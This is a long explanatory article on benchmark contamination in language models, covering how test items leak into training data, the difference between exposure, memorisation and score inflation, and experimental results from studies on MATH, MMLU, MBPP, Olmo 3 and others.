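# Choosing benchmark datasets that a language model is unlikely to have memorised

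## What a benchmark score means when the model has seen the test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to measure and compare language models. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. HumanEval consists of short programming problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks. When many developers have published scores on the same benchmark, it becomes a standard one, and readers can compare a new model's score with those of competing and earlier models.

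That comparison assumes, as a school exam does, that the candidate has not seen the test beforehand. This assumption often fails for language models because developers train them on much of the public web, and most benchmarks are public. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two hypothetical students who both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. Their scores alone don't show which student reasoned. With a language model, evaluators usually cannot inspect the training data to find out either.

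### Training and the cut-off date

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which they repeatedly adjust the model to better predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, divides pretraining into general pretraining, a shorter "midtraining" and an extension to long documents. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version had 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining, mostly web pages with some academic PDFs, then 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and reasoning. No person can read 5.9 trillion tokens, so developers know what is in them largely through automatic filters and searches.

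Test material can enter at any stage of a model's training, because each stage brings in its own data. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on sample requests paired with good answers. Ai2's instruction mixture for Olmo 3 has about 2.15 million of these examples. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. A program can score sums and code. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the order of these stages varies. Reinforcement learning comes last in OLMo 2 and before preference tuning in Apertus 1.5, while one version of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base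 model to reinforcement learning.

Descriptions of commercial models are much less detailed. Anthropic (2026) lists the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models, and possibly some user data, all cleaned and filtered. A reader can't tell from such a list whether the training data included a particular benchmark.

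Most developers state a training cut-off, the date after which no text entered the training data. A model cannot have trained on a test written after that date. But developers publish more than one kind of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of product documentation, lists the "training data cutoff" separately from the "reliable knowledge cutoff", which marks the end of the period that the model knows best. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page gives a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, whereas Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that the model was trained on data up to July 2025. A test published in April 2025 would look safe by the first date, but the model could have trained on it, so the later date is the one to use when judging exposure.

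### How test items reach the training data

Exposure here means that a test item or its answer was in a model's training data. Contamination is exposure to items from a benchmark that is later used to score the model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists four routes to contamination: the benchmark's own files, web pages about its items, instruction data that incorporates them, and deliberate inclusion.

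A model has most plainly seen a test when its training data included the test files. Benchmark authors usually put these files in public repositories, where programs that collect web text for pretraining pick them up. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave one HumanEval problem to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Baidu, and let it keep generating after it had answered. It wrote out the next four problems of the test, none of which was in the input, in their original order. It included the benchmark's reference solution to each and reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original. The order suggests that the training data included a copy of the test file, since a blog post about a single problem would not have shown which problems came next.

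Web pages about a benchmark are harder to keep out of training data. Teaching materials, blog posts and worked solutions often keep the structure of a problem but change its wording, so a filter that looks for exact copies misses them. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, note that new benchmarks spread quickly across repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, so a developer who wants to exclude one has to look for it in many places.

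Instruction data can contain test items because its makers often build it from existing benchmarks. Most benchmarks are divided into splits, one for training and another for testing, and using the training split is legitimate. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes how test items got into the training data for its model, Soofi S. One data source was supposed to contain paraphrased training splits from 25 benchmarks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has no training split. The whole test was published as a single split, labelled "train" by default. The team's software selected splits by name, so it included the test, in English and in machine-translated German. The items were paraphrased one by one, so the model was exposed to GPQA even if it never saw an exact copy. Three other benchmarks got in the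 same way. The team had not reported scores on those three, but disclosed them too so that nobody who later ran them on Soofi S would mistake the result for capability.

An accident like this fits the view in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmark validity, that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Some developers instead include evaluation datasets in a model's training deliberately, which *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calls "benchmark-specific training". The paper points out that they have a motive, because a model's rank on public leaderboards correlates with its commercial adoption. It leaves open how common the practice is, because the training data of the leading closed models is proprietary.

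A developer can also train a model for a test without using any of the test items, for instance by generating thousands of similar questions or drilling the model in the expected answer format. Gordienko and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both usefully distinguish this from contamination. It produces a familiarity effect, a gain in score because the material resembles what the model saw often in training, even if no test item was included. The effect can also be unintentional, because a widely used style of word problem will appear often on the web.

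### Seen, remembered, needed

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) finds no unified definition of contamination in the field. *FictionalQA* (2025) gives a fairly typical one, in which contamination is the leaking of test samples, or other information about the test, into training in a way that inflates performance. This definition includes both a cause, the leak, and its effect, the inflated score. Finding a test item in the training data is therefore not enough to show contamination without evidence that the leak also raised the model's score.

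Exposure means that test material appeared in the model's training data. Memorisation is the model's ability to reproduce specific training text or answers without working them out. Inflation is the amount that exposure or familiarity adds to a score. Exposure can occur without memorisation, and memorisation can occur without inflation.

A model can see a test item in training and retain almost nothing of it. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of models that differ only in whether their developers inserted test items into the training text. Methods that look for traces of an item in the model's output probabilities did little better than chance when the item had been inserted once, but were nearly perfect when it had been inserted 64 or 256 times.

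A model can also memorise a test item without scoring any better on it. The clearest demonstration is old and used models that are tiny by present standards. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) pretrained BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled items from classification tests, holding back some of the test items. They measured memorisation as how much better the model filled in the correct label for seen items than for unseen ones. They then fine-tuned the model for the task and measured exploitation as the difference in its accuracy between seen and unseen items. In one run on a five-way sentiment test, memorisation was 15% and exploitation was under 1%.

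Conversely, exploitation exceeded measured memorisation, reaching 17%, when the test items appeared only in the first third of pretraining. Magar and Schwartz suspect that the model held "implicit" memories which their fill-in test did not detect. If so, a model's failure to recite an item is weak evidence that the item did not help it.

Inflation is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires comparison with a model that usually does not exist. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines it relative to a "clean" model, one trained on the same general data without the contaminating part. No developer of a large commercial model trains a second one to make this comparison. Researchers can do it on a small scale. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, used invented programming tasks and found that exposure added between 3 and 11 percentage points. Such figures are specific to the tasks and training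 set-ups that produced them, so they cannot be used to correct another model's score.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model recalls 30% of a benchmark's items from training and gets 95% of those right. (Recall need not be perfect, and the published answer may be garbled in the copy the model saw.) On the remaining 70% it has to work the answer out, and it gets 60% right. Its score is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.285 + 0.420 = 0.705, or 70.5%.

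Suppose a model has seen 30% of a benchmark's items and answers 95% of those correctly, but only 60% of the rest. Its score is 70.5%, which is 10.5 points above its accuracy on the unseen items. How much the exposure inflated the score depends on which items leaked. If they are no easier or harder than the rest, the model would have got 60% of them right without exposure, so the inflation is also 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.105, or 10.5 points.

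If the leaked items are the easy ones, and the model would have solved 90% of them unaided, the clean score would have been 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 69%, so recall added only 1.5 points. If they are the hard ones, and the model would have solved only 20% of them, the clean score would have been 48%, and the inflation is 22.5 points. In all three cases the published score is 70.5% and accuracy on unseen items is 60%. Wei and colleagues make the same point with simulated tests with 30% of the items contaminated. Dropping the leaked items recovers the clean score when the leak was random, but gives too high a score when the leak fell mainly on hard questions, because the remaining questions are too easy.

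Of all these quantities an outsider sees only the total, and many different mixtures give the same total:

| Share of items recalled | Accuracy on recalled items | Accuracy on the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 95% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| 30% | 95% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 46.0% | 70.5% |

The models in the first and last rows would tie on a leaderboard. On new questions of the same kind, one would get about seven in ten right and the other fewer than half, again assuming that the leak was random. Someone who runs the model can also see which answers were right, but can't tell from a correct answer whether the model had memorised it.

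Developers are only somewhat better placed than outsiders to detect this kind of inflation. The Soofi S team tracked the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, during the phase of training that included the paraphrased GPQA items. The score rose from 32.3% to 43.4% without any sudden jump, while the score on HumanEval, which was not part of the incident, rose by 18.3 points. Droste and colleagues say that the inflation was indistinguishable from genuine improvement. They learned of the problem only because they had published the dataset and people outside the team read it. Those readers found that the model had been exposed to the test items, but nobody can tell from the trajectory how many of the 11 points came from that exposure.

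### Correcting the score or changing the test

An evaluator who suspects exposure can keep the standard benchmark and try to correct for it. This preserves comparison with earlier models, but as the example shows, the evaluator must estimate which items the model recalled and how it would have done on them otherwise. Only the model's developer can use the method Wei and colleagues propose for the first estimate, which is to plant some test items in the training data at known rates to learn what recall looks like in that model.

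The alternative is to use an unfamiliar dataset, one that the evaluator gives grounds to believe the model has seen little or nothing of. Al-Lawati and colleagues review the main options and find a drawback to each. Private test items make results harder for others to verify. Constantly refreshed items take a great deal of work and make results harder to compare over time because the test keeps changing. Rewording an old benchmark or removing its leaked items tends to make it less useful and change its difficulty. The evaluator must also justify calling the dataset unfamiliar, which a standard benchmark doesn't require, because a model may have seen a dataset that few people have heard of.

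## How much exposure to test items raises a score

Researchers can train versions of a model on text that contains the test items zero, one or many times, then compare their scores to measure how inflation grows with exposure. Training from scratch is expensive, so most of these experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones.

### Copies of a mathematics test

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, used MATH, a benchmark with a test set of 5,000 competition problems. For each problem, the model must write out a solution ending in an answer that software can check. The team pretrained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set. Every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The copies replaced some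 of the web text, so the amount of training for each model size stayed the same however many copies were included.

Scores changed little with up to about 10 copies of the test set in the training text, then jumped at about 100. One copy has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies are a large share of the training text, making up 2% of the largest model's 6.9 billion tokens and about a fifth of the smallest model's 680 million.

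To test whether the models had learned any mathematics from the copies, the team reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Scores on both versions stayed between 0% and 0.04% at every dose listed, up to 316 copies, so the gain depended on the exact text. However, models trained without copies also scored almost nothing, so the models lacked the mathematical skill to use a half-remembered solution. More capable models can gain even from semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words.

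### The fitted floor

A score only records whether the final answer is right. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss on the reference solutions, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to each correct token. Loss can reveal exposure too weak to change any answers.

Loss usually falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation on pretraining. For each number of copies *R*, the team fitted the curve

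L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where *C* is the computation spent on pretraining. The second term shrinks towards zero as *C* grows. What remains is *E*, the irreducible error, which is the loss that the fit predicts for unlimited computation. With no copies, *E* was 3.594, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 2.7% (e^−3.594). With 316 copies it was 0.0347, or about 97% per token. Almost all the models that had trained on even a single copy reached a loss below 3.594. If the fit is right, no amount of computation spent on the clean text would have got them there.

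A single copy did not noticeably raise the score, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. The floor is also an extrapolation from five small models, with one training run per condition, and it depends on the curve keeping its shape at any scale.

### Why long solutions are harder to recite

To recite a solution, a model has to get every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 99% and samples from those probabilities, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. A model is therefore less likely to reproduce a memorised answer when the answer is longer or the sampling temperature is higher. At temperature 0 the model always picks its most probable token, and higher temperatures make other tokens more likely.

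Scores held steady up to a sampling temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test items, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, the same change removed about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

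Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a second curve, in which the loss at the *t*-th token of a solution is E + A·t^(−α), with constants fitted separately for each model. Adding up the losses gives the probability of reciting a solution of *T* tokens:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A/(1 − α) · (T^(1−α) − 1)).

If *E* is clearly above zero, this probability falls exponentially with the length of the solution. If *E* is close to zero and α is at most 1, it still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If *E* is close to zero and α is above 1, the probability levels off at e^(−A/(α−1)), because the model becomes more certain faster than the chances of an error accumulate. Raising the temperature acts roughly like lowering α, so it can cause errors in a solution that the model recites perfectly at temperature 0.

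### LeakScale: each task as its own control

In the MATH experiment, the clean and contaminated models each came from a single, separate training run. Singh designed LeakScale to compare performance on the same tasks with and without exposure, using much larger models that had already been trained.

Each task is a short program with one value missing. A Python task might select all records above some threshold and offer 3, 5, 7 and 9 as possible thresholds. The task also has a code, and a private registry assigns one of the four values to that code. The task doesn't reveal which value is assigned, so a model that has not seen the registry entry can only guess and will be right a quarter of the time. Software inserts the model's choice into the program and runs the program on hidden data. Singh had tried all four values beforehand and kept only tasks in which exactly one value passed every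 check and each wrong value failed at least a quarter of the checks.

Singh then split the 2,048 tasks into halves, A and B, and trained two adapters for each combination of model and programming language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the model's own weights stay unchanged. Singh trained adapter A only on the registry entries for half A, and adapter B only on those for half B. Each entry appeared 32 times in each of two formats. Both adapters then attempted every task. For a task in half A, adapter A gives the exposed result and adapter B the unexposed one. The effect of exposure is the average difference in accuracy between the exposed and unexposed adapters. Neither task difficulty nor the extra training can explain this difference, because the exposed and unexposed results cover the same tasks and come from adapters with equally large training sets.

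Singh ran this with Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, models with 7 and 31 billion parameters, on tasks in Python and in the database language SQL. The gains are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model and language | Unexposed accuracy | Exposed accuracy | Gain, original task | Gain, reworded | Gain, restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 (2.78–3.66) | 3.21 (2.80–3.62) | 3.28 (2.85–3.72) |
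| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 (5.71–8.68) | 7.50 (6.06–8.94) | 2.80 (1.80–3.80) |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 (9.85–11.47) | 10.31 (9.47–11.16) | 5.60 (5.08–6.11) |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 (2.97–5.56) | 4.09 (2.88–5.30) | 4.51 (3.26–5.76) |

Exposure raised accuracy in every case, but the models recalled only 4% to 14% of the values they had seen, assuming they guessed whenever they didn't recall one. Perfect recall would have raised accuracy by 75 points. The size of the gain also depends on settings that Singh fixed in advance, including the temperature and a factor that scales the adapter's influence.

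The gains under rewording are compatible with the MATH result because the two experiments changed different things. Restructuring a LeakScale task renames its tables, columns or fields but keeps the code and the correct value, so a model that has learned which value belongs to the code can still use that fact. Renumbering a MATH problem changes the answer, so a memorised solution no longer helps.

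### How further training wears the effect away

Singh's adapters went straight from exposure to the test. A leak early in pretraining is different, because the model goes on to train on a great deal of other text. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured how much of the effect survives. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and removed near-duplicates so that a leaked question would not give away the answer to a supposedly unseen one. They kept 10,000 questions out of training and inserted others between 4 and 144 times at random points. Accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter was as follows:

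| Parameters | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four repetitions raised the smallest model's score by 6 points, whereas ten copies of MATH had barely raised the scores of models of similar size. The answer format probably explains much of the difference. On a multiple-choice question, exposure only has to make the right option more probable than a few others, while on MATH the model has to get a whole sequence of tokens right.

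Repeating test items in the training data raised scores more in larger models and less in models trained on more text. When all models trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four repetitions added 5 points at 124 million parameters and 20 points at 1.6 billion. When the 124-million-parameter model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, 12 repetitions added 18 points, but at 300 tokens per parameter the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Many recent models are in this data-rich range. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter.

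Bordt and colleagues traced the decline to forgetting. In one run they inserted the questions only between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, then continued with clean text. Every number of repetitions still gave an advantage after a further 20 tokens per parameter, but none did after 100, not even 144 repetitions. Part of the effect remained when the model cycled through the same 100 million tokens of clean text rather than new text. They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, partway through training OLMo-7B, an open model from Ai2. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 13% of the remaining training.

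Weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step, partly explains this forgetting. With learning rate γ and decay setting λ, each step multiplies the weights by (1 − γλ), which also shrinks the contribution of every earlier update. If γ averages 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. Forgetting in the experiments was faster than this formula implies, so Bordt and colleagues use it as a cautious estimate for models they could not retrain. It suggests that OLMo-7B has forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The estimate is rough because an early update also influences later ones, and it does not show that Llama has forgotten the other 90% of its data.

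### Tests with larger models

In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, or 140 per parameter. Repeating test questions four times in the training text raised the model's score on them by about 1 point, and repeating them 144 times raised it by 19. In the earlier study, the same numbers of repetitions added 16 and 43 points for a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter. This supports the claim that more training text weakens the effect. But forgetting was incomplete this time, since the effect of 144 repetitions early in training was still detectable after 100 tokens per parameter of clean text.

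*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), among the largest of these pretraining experiments, trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with test items inserted up to 256 times. In the 100-billion-token runs, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. The same number of copies had less effect in the 500-billion-token runs. When the items appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion model showed no sign of having memorised them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than if they had been spread throughout. Training on some of a test's items generally did not help with the others. On WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, models did worse on leaked items in a new answer format than on items they had never seen.

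Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, studied translation, again at 1 and 8 billion parameters. They inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies of test sentences with their reference translations, and measured BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with the reference. The copies inflated scores by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger. Even one copy had an effect, perhaps because a partly remembered sentence earns credit under BLEU, while a partly remembered solution earns none on MATH. Inserting only the original sentences, or only the translations, had small and inconsistent effects. Spreading the copies evenly through training inflated scores the most, even more than inserting them late, which is the opposite of the Hubble result. Bordt and colleagues also found spaced repetition the most effective. In all three studies, however, early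 exposure had the smallest lasting effect.

### When fine-tuning brings the effect back

Post-training can bring back a score gain from contamination that disappeared during pretraining. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining existing models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters for 25 billion tokens. They put five copies each of GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short Python exercises) into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of this pretraining, the contaminated models scored about the same as uncontaminated ones. They then fine-tuned both groups on the tests' legitimate training splits, or applied reinforcement learning. In nearly every case, the contaminated models then scored 2 to 4 points higher than the uncontaminated ones.

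On a test the size of GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, two equally good models can differ by 3 points by chance, so the consistent pattern is stronger evidence than any single gap. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on similar tests that had not leaked, which suggests that some of their gain was real learning.

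Schaeffer and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning depends on how many copies of the test a model has seen. Fine-tuning on MATH's own training split lowered the test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, made no difference at 10, and raised the loss above 10. On renumbered problems, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The heavily exposed models were getting better at this kind of problem while forgetting the solutions they had memorised. A drop in test score after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the effect of contamination is fading. Kocyigit and Yildirim used five copies, which is within the range where fine-tuning helped, so the two results are compatible.

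### From small models to frontier models

None of these numbers measures how much exposure inflates a frontier model's score. The largest model in the MATH experiment has only 344 million parameters, and scale changes the effect of exposure in two opposing ways. Larger models remember more from the same number of copies, but their developers also train them on far more text, which dilutes each copy. At 100 copies, where scores jumped, MATH made up 2% of the largest model's training text. The same share of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's general pretraining would be more than 80,000 copies. If the share is what matters, an accidental leak will never come close to 2%, but the single-copy effects in the 8-billion-parameter models show that much smaller shares can raise a score.

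Frontier models also differ in kind from models that score zero on MATH without help. A model that can already solve most of a test has less to gain from memorising it, but it may be able to use hints, partial solutions or reworded copies that a small model cannot. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot show how memory and real ability interact. LeakScale uses more capable models but does not test this interaction, because reasoning cannot reveal the private value.

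How researchers expose a model to test items also matters. Inserting exact copies at random points is simpler than leakage from the web, where a problem may appear once in full, several times in part and many times in discussion. LeakScale and similar experiments use fine-tuning instead of pretraining, repeating the material intensively and stopping soon afterwards. Kocyigit and colleagues warn that such late exposure may exaggerate the effect of a leak in pretraining. Fine-tuning more closely resembles a leak through instruction data, which developers use near the end of training, when little new text follows to weaken the effect.

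## How familiarity raises scores without a copy of the test

Developers usually clean training data by searching for long runs of words or characters that also occur in a benchmark. This search misses test problems that someone has reworded, translated or solved in another programming language. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call training on this material soft contamination. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the problem in the text is enough to solve the test item. This includes training problems that are more general than the test item.

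### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Ai2 publishes the training data for Olmo 3, so outsiders can search it. Spiesberger and colleagues took all the post-training data for the instruction-following version and a 1% sample of the pretraining text, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. For each test item, the team ranked the training texts by their cosine similarity to it, a measure of how alike two lists are.

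Similar texts may not pose the same problem, so the team used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge the candidates for two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces (a set of 468 competition problems). It compared each test item with 100 candidates from each of five training datasets, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs it flagged. Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems.

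To measure the judge's errors, the team labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge identified at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same problem. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training problem was more general than the test item. It wrongly classed at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, but false matches accumulate when the judge sees many candidates for each item. The judge wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match 99% of the time, although the recheck should remove some of these. The MBPP result is better supported because the single closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of items. For CodeForces that share was only 28%, so the 76% figure depends much more on the deeper search.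 However, the judge accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the labelled sample.

The figures also depend on a broad definition of a matching pair. In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs, the two problems have different statements and share only the algorithm that solves them. Such problems can still be very similar. In one MBPP pair, the test problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the training problem is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second.

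Other MBPP items are so elementary that a large collection of code could hardly lack them. One asks for the volume of a sphere, and its match is a one-line function in another language. (The function actually gives the wrong volume, because its language rounds 4/3 down to 1, but the judge had instructions to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions.)

### What standard cleaning removes

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published cleaning methods on the duplicate pairs they had found:

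| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| GPT-4: shared run of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared run of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages may understate how well the methods work on raw text, because Ai2 had already cleaned this corpus and may have removed the easiest cases. They show that running more methods of the same kind would not have helped much. Of the nine model releases whose cleaning methods the team surveyed, only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a check based on meaning, and it gives no details.

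Comparing texts by meaning is more practical for small datasets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a semantic assessment. That makes about 5 million possible pairs, whereas the Olmo 3 search had some 350 million texts to compare with each test item.

Even exact copies of test questions can end up in training data. The Olmo 3 search found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement learning data. Ai2 has since corrected this.

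### What the model learns from duplicates

To measure the effect of duplicates on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. These were MuSR's 250 long murder mysteries with two suspects each, ZebraLogic, and MBPP. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on the original items of both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark for each, to see whether any gain carried over. They used TrueDetective (more mysteries) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

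| Benchmark and fine-tuning data | Accuracy, seen half | Accuracy, unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, same mysteries retold | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
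| MBPP, none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Accuracy rose by about 20 points on MuSR mysteries the model had never seen in any form. Fine-tuning on the non-duplicate training texts most similar to a benchmark had little effect on MuSR and MBPP, and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%. Similar subject matter was therefore not enough to produce the gains.

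The solutions probably mattered as much as the stories. Fine-tuned Olmo 3 reached about 87% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the solutions, but about 82% when GPT-4.1 mini did. GPT-4.1 mini also scores lower on these mysteries, at 84% to Opus's 92%. Olmo 3 seems to have learned how its teacher works through a murder mystery, which would explain why its scores on the seen and unseen halves rose together.

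Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation when it reaches unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. The evidence that gains reach unseen items is much stronger than the evidence that they don't reach related benchmarks. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, so that test might not show an improvement in solving mysteries. ARC-Challenge has little to do with logic puzzles, and the ZebraLogic duplicates produced no gain that could have carried over. Semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the model's score by almost 12 points on HumanEval, the only closely related benchmark on which it was well above chance.

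The team also tested a rate of duplicates meant to be realistic. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for MBPP items were true duplicates, which gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four retellings of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on the unseen mysteries was 11.4 points higher than after clean fine-tuning. The differences for two Qwen models of similar size were 9.9 and 11.4 points.

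That amount of exposure is high for MuSR, though. The search had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, while murder mysteries made up 5% of the fine-tuning set in the experiment. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 also arose because the clean model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The experiment shows that a modest number of retold items can raise scores across a whole benchmark, but the 10-point figure is not an estimate of inflation in any released model.

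### Practice on the format

Familiarity can also raise scores when the training data contains no semantic duplicates of test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study one cause, which they call training on the test task. It includes adding question-and-answer data to pretraining and choosing a pretraining mixture because models trained on it do well on benchmarks.

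They compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. Because developers began to report such practices in late 2023, they divided the models at November of that year and fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used for pretraining, *c* is the point where models begin to do better than guessing, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computation. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

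The proposed adjustment gives every model the same practice before testing it. For MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ fell to half a point on both benchmarks, too little to distinguish from zero. The team also created the gap deliberately by giving older models one round of practice. These models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it, and the difference disappeared once both groups had received the full practice.

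Much of the MMLU gap came from the answer format. MMLU lists four options, and the model chooses one. In cloze scoring, the prompt leaves out the list, and the model's answer is whichever option it rates most probable as a continuation of the question. Under cloze scoring, the newer models' advantage on MMLU shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8. They also had no clear advantage on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag (a test of common sense), both of which normally use cloze scoring. When the team rewrote those two as multiple-choice tests, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points.

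Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that the newer models were better at multiple-choice questions and had probably not memorised MMLU. The cloze result alone doesn't rule out memorisation, because a leaked question might help a model only in the format in which it leaked. The effect of practice is harder to explain as the result of a leak, because fine-tuning on other benchmarks' questions also closed the gap on the rewritten ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.

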